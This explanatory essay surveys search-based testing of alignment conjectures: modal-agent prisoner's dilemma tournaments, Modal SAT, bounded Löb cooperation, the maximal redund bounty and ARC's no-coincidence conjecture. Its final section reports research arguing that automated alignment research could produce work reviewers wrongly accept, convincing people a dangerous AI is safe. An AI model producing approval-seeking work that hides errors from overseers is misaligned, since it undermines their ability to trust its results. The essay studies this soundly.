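Provability logic, the logic of the □ symbol, turns a match into a short calculation. The calculation finds both agents' actions at level 0, then at level 1, and so on. The only rule it needs for □ is that □φ is true at a level if φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has nothing below it, so every □ claim is true there. The outcome of the match is the pair of actions that stops changing as the level rises.

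When FairBot plays against itself, the claim "PA proves that my opponent cooperates" counts as true at level 0, so both cooperate. At level 1 the claim is true because both cooperated at level 0, so both cooperate again, and the same happens at every higher level. Löb's theorem works in the same way. If □φ → φ is true at every level, then φ is true at level 0, therefore at level 1, and so on.

Against DefectBot, which always defects, FairBot still cooperates at level 0. It defects at level 1 and every later level, because DefectBot's defection at level 0 is below all of them. The match settles on mutual defection.

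FairBot has one weakness, which is that it cooperates even with CooperateBot, an agent that always cooperates, and so earns 2 where it could have earned 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates if both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. In the calculation, using PA+1 simply means ignoring level 0. The results are as follows, with the action of the agent named first on the left (C for cooperate, D for defect):

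| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot, DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot, DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot, CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, C |
| PrudentBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot, PrudentBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |

PrudentBot needs the stronger system for its second test, which checks that the opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 and defects from level 1 onwards, so it passes only because the stronger system excludes level 0. With PA alone, level 0 would count, and PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against itself.

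*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that a modal agent's action in a match eventually stops changing from one level to the next. Its argument is that □φ requires φ to hold at every lower level, so once φ fails, □φ is false at all later levels. A match involves finitely many □ claims, and each can switch only once, so the switching must end.

A program can stop as soon as no □ claim has changed truth value between two consecutive levels, because each level depends only on the claims at the level below. A program that compared only the agents' actions could stop too early. When PrudentBot plays CooperateBot, for example, both cooperate at levels 0 and 1, so the program would stop there and report the wrong outcome.

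### Looking for an agent that exploits another

Since an algorithm can compute the outcome of every match, a program can list modal agents in order of size and test whether any of them exploits a proposed strategy. The evaluator checks each candidate, and a reader can confirm a small counterexample by filling in a table like the one above.

TrollBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. It is exploited by an agent whose only rule is to cooperate if PA proves that the opponent defects. This agent cooperates with DefectBot at every level, so TrollBot cooperates with the agent at every level. The agent cooperates with TrollBot at level 0 but defects from level 1 onwards, because TrollBot cooperates at the lower levels. A search that started with the smallest agents would find this one almost at once.

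Larger agents soon become too numerous to list. An agent that consults k provability claims needs an action for each of the 2ᵏ combinations of answers, which allows 2^(2ᵏ) different rules. There are 16 rules for two claims, 65,536 for four and more than 4 billion for five.

For some questions, a proof makes the search unnecessary. PrudentBot looks at how its opponent treats a third party, and Barasz and colleagues proved that no agent can do as well without this. Suppose an agent considers only how its opponent acts towards it, and reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot. FairBot keeps cooperating only if the agent has cooperated at every level. FairBot then cooperates at every level too, exactly as CooperateBot does, so the agent can't tell the two apart and must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

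A search that finds no counterexample can also mislead. JustBot cooperates with any opponent that provably cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because it behaves identically to FairBot and modal agents must treat the two alike. But an ordinary program can exploit it by checking its opponent's code, cooperating with FairBot and defecting against every other opponent. A search over modal agents of every size would never find this program.

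Size limits also cause problems. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of agents, WaitFairBot, that defect up to some level K and then behave like FairBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with a WaitFairBot whose K is large enough, because the modal agent will have settled on defection by the time WaitFairBot starts behaving like FairBot. An agent that does well against every opponent up to a given size may therefore do badly against opponents of the next size up.

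### Modal SAT and Exploit

Scott Garrabrant asked how high a score a modal agent can get if it plays each agent on a given list once, and how to find the agent that achieves it. To study this, Garrabrant defined a yes-or-no problem called Modal SAT. The input is two lists of modal agents. The question is whether some modal agent M defects against every agent on one list and gets every agent on the other to cooperate with it. In the special case called Exploit, both lists contain the same single agent, so M has to defect against that agent while getting it to cooperate.

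Garrabrant stated that Modal SAT is NP-hard, which roughly means that a fast method for it would also solve SAT quickly. To see why, take a SAT formula with m variables. For each variable xᵢ, let Yᵢ be an agent that defects below level i and cooperates from level i onwards, and let M's action against Yᵢ represent the value of xᵢ. For each clause, add an agent that M must get to cooperate. For example, the agent for x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ cooperates if it can prove, ignoring all levels up to m, that M cooperates with Y₁ or defects against Y₂. From level m + 1 onwards, M can tell all the Yᵢ apart, so it can play any assignment. A suitable M therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

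Garrabrant also expected to prove that Modal SAT, Exploit and two variants are no harder than SAT, but had not worked through all the details. One variant requires that no agent can exploit M. The other requires M to cooperate with itself. In *modal sat self cooperation*, Garrabrant argues that this second requirement does not affect whether a solution exists, because if some M solves the original problem, some M′ solves it and also cooperates with itself.

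M′ copies M against every agent on the lists. It also cooperates with one very slow agent, defects against another that is one level slower, and cooperates with any opponent that treats these two agents the same way. The agents on the lists are too simple to tell the two slow agents apart, so they never trigger this rule, but M′ does and therefore cooperates with itself.

A reader found a counterexample to the first version of this proof. Let M be DefectBot, and let the list contain an agent that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects. This agent cooperates with DefectBot. The original M′ cooperated at level 0, which was enough to make the agent defect from level 1 onwards. Garrabrant acknowledged the error and changed the rules so that M′ only copies M at low levels. A program that ran the construction on small agents would probably have caught the error too.

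### What the software has done

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes the outcome of a match between two modal agents, and it was used to check the results in the 2014 paper. According to *A primer on provability logic*, deciding whether a formula of provability logic is provable is PSPACE-complete, which probably makes it harder than SAT in the worst case. The program was still fast enough for the 2014 paper's examples. Matches are also easier than formulas in general, because they contain no free variables and settle within as many levels as they have □ claims. Barasz also began writing a solver for practical cases of Modal SAT.

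In 2015, two researchers extended the evaluator to an agent that takes the action it can prove leads to the best outcome, or a default action if it finds no such proof. They tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on proofs in PA. The predictor leaves a million dollars for the player only if it predicts that the player will turn down a smaller sum. According to the program, the agent always takes its default action, which contradicted a proof the researchers had worked out on a whiteboard. They rechecked their proof, found a mistake, and then proved the program's answer by hand.

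### Other games

The level-by-level method works for any game with finitely many actions, but some of these games have no equilibrium among modal agents. In matching pennies, each of two players picks heads or tails, and one wins if the picks match while the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that for any finite set of modal agents, a single modal agent beats all of them. At each level, it plays the move that would have beaten its opponent's move at the level below, and it stops changing its move after a fixed level. Its opponents' moves all stop changing eventually, so it wins every match if that fixed level is high enough. The proof therefore constructs a counterexample to any proposed strategy for this game without any search. Matching pennies has no equilibrium even if players choose their modal agents at random, but equilibria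 do exist if the agents themselves can randomise.

A comment on that post calls the study of such matches "increasingly deprecated", and a comment on Arbital's *Modal combat* describes it as no longer essential to the research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted the original project. Both commenters preferred logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Levine explains their defining condition by treating the probabilities as prices at which no trader that runs in polynomial time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits. Logical inductors are more realistic for an agent that faces an unfamiliar program, but they lack the yes-or-no claims that make matches between modal agents easy to evaluate. They therefore seem a poor choice for counterexample search.

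### Agents with a limited proof budget

Real programs can't search through all proofs. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) studies a FairBot that searches only proofs up to length k. Two copies of this FairBot still cooperate once k is large enough.

The levels no longer settle such matches, and running the programs is impractical because there are far too many proofs to go through. Each outcome therefore has to be proved as a theorem. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* gives machine-checked outcomes in Lean for nine programs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) went further in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, with about 159,000 lines of Lean, most written by language-model agents over two months. The formalization covers 78 pairings of 12 programs and decides the outcomes of 69.

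The outcome of bounded FairBot against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, had been an open problem. Without limits on proof length, two levels are enough to find the outcome. At level 0, FairBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. From level 1 onwards, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

For the bounded case, Duclaux and colleagues use a symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each of the two programs into the other, so they must take opposite actions. Since FairBot can't be exploited, it must be the one that defects, and CupodBot cooperates.

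They also refute a published claim about an agent that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch, Dennis and Russell described this agent in 2022 and stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but it defects against everyone once its budget is large enough. The unbounded calculation points to the same answer in one line. The agent defects at level 0, which makes the "if" part false and the whole claim true, so it defects at level 1 and, by the same reasoning, at every later level. Calculating the levels is a quick way to test claims about bounded agents, but it doesn't prove them.

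PrudentBot shows why results about unbounded agents don't prove the same results for bounded ones. Its second test requires a proof that an opponent's proof search fails. Unbounded agents can get this proof from PA+1, but bounded agents have to fit it into their budget. Nobody knows the length of the shortest proof that no contradiction can be proved in n symbols or fewer. The nine undecided pairings all depend on that length, as does the bounded PrudentBot's cooperation with itself and with FairBot if both of its tests have the same budget. Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their theorems would hold for bounded agents with the right parameters, which now looks too confident.

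Even for FairBot, the proofs show only that some sufficient k exists. Levine proposes a small experiment that would run bounded proof search in a weak logical system on pairs of simple agents and record the smallest budget at which each pair starts to cooperate.

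## Which other alignment conjectures could search test, and which lie beyond it?

Few conjectures in alignment theory are as easy to test as claims about modal agents. The difficulty of testing a conjecture depends on its logical form, the work needed to check a candidate, and the likely size of a witness.

| Conjecture | What would refute it | Checking it | Likely size of a witness | Best method |
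|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modal agent exploits a given strategy | One agent | A short calculation | Often very small | Listing agents in order of size |
| The natural latents theorem holds with a constant of 3 | One pair of variables | A proof about every deterministic latent | Probably dozens of values | Numerical optimisation, then exact arithmetic |
| Any two variables have a best summary of what they share (a maximal redund) | A family of pairs whose errors keep growing | A short proof | No upper limit | Reasoning |
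| Every circuit with a certain very unlikely property has a short explanation | A proof that no verifier works | Reading or formalising the proof | No finite witness | None known |
| Whatever behaves like an agent is built like one | Unclear until someone fixes the definitions | Unclear | Unclear | Work on definitions |

### The maximal redund problem

Suppose two cameras film the same room from different sides. Each feed contains some information that the other feed also contains, and a redund is a variable that captures some of this shared information. In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, which Wentworth and Lorell posted in May 2025, a redund Γ over X and Y has to meet only the redundancy conditions for a stochastic natural latent:

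I(Γ;X|Y) ≤ ε and I(Γ;Y|X) ≤ ε.

A redund may carry only a small part of what X and Y share. A maximal redund Ω has to cover everything that any redund carries, which means meeting three conditions:

- Ω is itself a redund.
- For every redund Γ, someone who knows Ω learns almost nothing more about Γ from X and Y.
- X and Y together nearly determine Ω.

Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a maximal redund always exists, with errors of at most a small multiple of ε (a factor of 2 or 3 would have been enough). They added another $500 because a good enough proof would also have settled the conjecture about stochastic and deterministic natural latents. In August 2025 they withdrew the extra $500 after claiming it themselves with the proof that later failed.

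The problem is easy when ε is zero, because the block label that settles the exact case of the natural latents conjecture is also a maximal redund. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* traces this label to work by Gács and Körner in 1973 and shows that slight noise can make it useless. If X and Y are copies of the same fair bit, the label is that bit. If Y instead copies X 99% of the time and is an independent fair bit the other 1%, every combination of values is possible, so there is only one block and the label carries no information, even though X and Y still have 0.955 bits of mutual information.

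A commenter on the bounty post proposed a numerical test of the approximate version. A program would train Ω to have as much entropy as the conditions allow, train other redunds to be as unlike Ω as possible, and check whether Ω still accounts for them. The same commenter then thought of a counterexample.

Let X be n fair bits, and let Y be a copy of X in which each bit has flipped with a small probability p. Any single bit of X is a redund with error ε = h(p), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Since Ω has to account for all n redunds, it must carry information about every bit. A copy of either X or Y does this, but its redundancy error is nε.

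The commenter pointed out that this argument doesn't rule out a better-chosen Ω that keeps most of the shared information at a much lower cost. The commenter asked OpenAI's o3 to prove that no such Ω exists, but did not verify the answer.

A short argument closes the gap. For a single pair of bits, all four combinations are possible, so a variable with no redundancy error carries no information about the pair. An Ω that leaves, say, at most half a bit of uncertainty about X must therefore have some redundancy error. Some such Ω attains the lowest possible error, so that minimum is a positive number c, which depends on p but not on n. The n pairs are independent, so their errors add up to at least nc. If p stays fixed and n grows, ε doesn't change while the error of Ω grows without limit. So no bound that depends only on ε and shrinks to zero with it can hold, which rules out every constant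 multiple of ε.

A later comment gives a second counterexample, with a preprint and code. X is again a string of n fair bits, and Y equals X except that the whole string is erased with probability ε. Each bit of X is a redund with error ε. The comment states that Ω then needs an error of about nε. That figure is too high for long strings, because Ω can be a copy of Y. The copy's only redundancy error is the uncertainty about whether the string was erased, which is about ε · [log₂(1/ε) + 1.44] for any string length. For ε = 0.000001 this is about 21ε. The example still refutes every bound that is a constant multiple of ε, since log₂(1/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks, and no other choice of Ω avoids this growth when n is large. It does not rule out a bound proportional to ε · log₂(1/ε), as the noisy bits do.

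The comment asked Wentworth and Lorell to judge the example under the bounty's provision for counterexamples, but no ruling appears beneath the post. In August 2026 a reader of *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* asked Lorell about progress on redunds, but the reply dealt only with another question. The conjecture as posed is false, but the natural latents theorem is unaffected because it is a weaker claim and has its own Lean proof.

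The commenter who proposed the noisy bits also suggested repairing the conjecture, either by letting the permitted error grow with the amount of shared information in Ω or by judging a redund by the fraction of its entropy that is shared. In the noisy example this fraction is the same for one bit as for n bits, so the example does not refute the second version. The commenter also suspected that the conjecture might be true if limited to variables with a sparse, hierarchical structure.

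The numerical test would probably have been misleading. A string of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a search over variables with up to ten values would include noisy strings of at most three bits. For those strings, a copy of X is within the factor of 3 specified in the bounty. The failure becomes clear only as n grows, and a person or a language model can see that by reasoning about independent copies.

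For some distributions, a formula gives the answer without a search or a counterexample. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* considers two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ. The simplest latent that fully accounts for their dependence has a redundancy error of ½ log₂(1 + ρ) for each variable, which approaches half a bit as the two become nearly identical. The post reports that half a bit is the minimum for any latent with no mediation error. A latent with a little of both kinds of error can reduce the larger error to about a fifth of a bit.

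### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if nobody could prove it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits. The centre looks for explanations of how trained neural networks achieve their performance, and it believes such explanations exist because of the same principle.

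A reversible circuit turns each string of bits into another string of the same length and never sends two inputs to the same output. Take strings of 3n bits, and call an input a match if both it and its output end in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the strings, each of these inputs has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of being a match. One would therefore expect about 2ⁿ matches, and the chance of having none is approximately

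(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 3 this formula gives 0.0003, and an exact calculation for a random shuffle of the 512 strings gives 0.0001. For n = 10 the chance is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits have no matches for an obvious reason. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros produces an output that ends in ones. The conjecture is roughly that every circuit without matches has some structure that accounts for this, and that a fast program can recognise the structure once someone points it out. Formally, it claims that there is a verifier, an algorithm that receives a circuit and a string of advice, runs in polynomial time and behaves as follows:

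- For every circuit without matches, it accepts some advice string of polynomial length.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, it accepts no advice string.

Here "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The verifier is less strict than a proof checker, because it may accept advice about a few circuits that do have matches.

Because this conjecture is about whether a verifier exists, refuting it requires a proof that every possible verifier fails. A single circuit that needs very long advice doesn't rule out even one verifier, because a larger polynomial can accommodate any finite number of exceptions. Ruling out a verifier requires either an infinite family of matchless circuits whose shortest accepted advice grows faster than any polynomial, or a demonstration that the verifier accepts advice for more than 1% of random circuits. For small circuits,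 a SAT solver could help with the second approach by searching for advice that the verifier wrongly accepts.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that refuting the conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. A circuit with a match has a short certificate, the match itself. If NP = coNP, then circuits without matches also have short certificates. A verifier could check those, so the conjecture would be true. The post's author is nevertheless inclined to think that the conjecture is false.

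A proof of the conjecture may be equally out of reach. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they probably can't rule out a circuit that purely by chance has no matches. The center still considers it realistic to find a specific verifier that very likely works.

A program could test some smaller claims related to the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, the 99% can rise as close to 100% as one likes, at least among circuits that have matches. The assumption is roughly that translating one problem into another doesn't concentrate all the hard cases among circuits that fool the verifier. The paper's author suggests that experiments might support this assumption. A researcher at the centre replied that the stronger conjecture seemed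 plausible anyway, but saw no clear reason to expect the extra assumption to be true.

Search could also test the estimate of how rare matchless circuits are. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, writes that the centre would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had no matches, since having none would no longer be a surprising coincidence. For n = 3, a program needs to run each circuit on only 64 inputs, and a million random shuffles would include about 100 without matches. A much larger number among a million random circuits would be a warning. But circuits this small may have too few layers to mix their inputs well, so the more important test is whether the fraction falls towards zero as n grows.

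Search might also find a verifier that satisfies the conjecture's wording for an uninteresting reason. In one earlier version, about circuits that output 1 on every input, a verifier could succeed by trying a few random inputs and ignoring the advice. An even earlier version, about counting triangles in random graphs, turned out to be true, but the researchers learned little about explanations from its proof. If someone finds a similar trick for reversible circuits, the centre intends to revise the conjecture. It thinks an unsatisfying proof is more likely than an unsatisfying refutation.

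### The agent-like structure problem

A system behaves like an agent if it reaches the same goal from many starting points and despite disturbances. The agent-like structure problem is whether such a system must also be built like an agent, with one part that represents the world and another that searches for good actions. Altair's problem about world models and Wentworth's question about systems that steer distant parts of the world are both versions of this problem.

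An obvious counterexample is a lookup table that lists the right action for every possible history of observations. It can behave perfectly without modelling or searching anything. But if each step brings one yes-or-no observation, a table for 20 steps needs more than a million entries, and one for 300 steps needs more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. A sensible conjecture therefore limits the system's size so that it can't list every case.

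Testing a conjecture about world models and search requires defining both terms in a way that a checker can apply to arbitrary programs, which is the hard part. Suppose the environments are all the mazes on a five-by-five grid, the candidates are all programs with up to 200 instructions, and a program counts as having a world model if an observer can read the program's position in the maze from its memory. Program search could then look for a program that solves every maze without a world model.

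A successful search would reveal more about the definition than about agents. If the program stores its position in scrambled form, researchers will want to let the observer use a decoding rule. But if they allow any decoding rule, a program that only records everything it has seen and done will often qualify, because its position can be worked out from the record. The definition needs a limit on decoding that excludes the recording program but not the scrambling one, and a search program has no score it could use to find that limit.

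Counterexamples are still useful at this stage because they can rule out a bad definition in an afternoon, before anyone spends months trying to prove a theorem about it. But refuting one finite version wouldn't meet Wentworth's standard for disproving the original claim.

### Is theory easier to automate safely?

Counterexample search matters for alignment only if theorems about alignment matter. Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, is betting that they do. It plans to use AI systems heavily in theoretical and experimental research, and its list of promising areas includes agent foundations and games between programs that read each other's code. Coefficient Giving has granted it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing it needs.

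Resolution argues that theory makes automated research easier to check. An experimental score can improve without the AI becoming safer, whereas a false lemma has no valid proof. Resolution writes that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Researchers who use both proofs and experiments can discard a promising idea if it fails either a proof attempt or an experiment. Resolution doesn't expect proofs to be enough, because its theories will describe simplified versions of real systems. So it wants to test even formally proved results by experiment.

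Resolution also concedes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. People learn through long experience which theorems are worth proving, and the organisation says current models have less of this judgement than the best human researchers.

Part of the case for doubt comes from two founders of Resolution, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with two co-authors, argues that automated alignment research could persuade its users that a dangerous AI is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive anyone.

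The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, from fuzzy ones. Experts reliably agree on what counts as success in a crisp task. Deciding what a result implies about a future AI is fuzzy, and human judgement on such questions can be systematically wrong. Training a model on that judgement teaches it to produce work that people approve of, so its remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Models may also make mistakes no human would make, and produce more work than people have time to review.

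In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because a mistake might become apparent only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

They also describe a failure that can occur even when every individual result is correct. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that the next AI is safe, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten fail together, so someone who treats them as independent will be far too confident. Existing methods for supervising AI work break a hard question into easier ones, but they lack a good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

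Resolution agrees that some mistakes in work guided by research taste will be very hard to catch, and it isn't confident that automation will succeed in time. It proposes running many lines of research within one organisation, so that researchers who discover an obstacle in one area can warn the others. This should help people notice shared problems, but errors could also become more correlated if a single organisation uses the same few models.

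In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about experimental work, because much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) supports this for problems with clear measurements. It studied automated researchers working on ten alignment failures, with a baseline of 28 people with experience in technical AI safety. According to the study, its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, the kind that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

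Checked counterexamples and Lean proofs belong at the crisp end because their correctness doesn't depend on how reliable the model is. Checking removes one source of correlated error, but shared definitions are another. If ten correct theorems all use a definition of "agent" that fits no real system, none of them applies to a real AI, and searching for counterexamples won't reveal the problem because the theorems are true.
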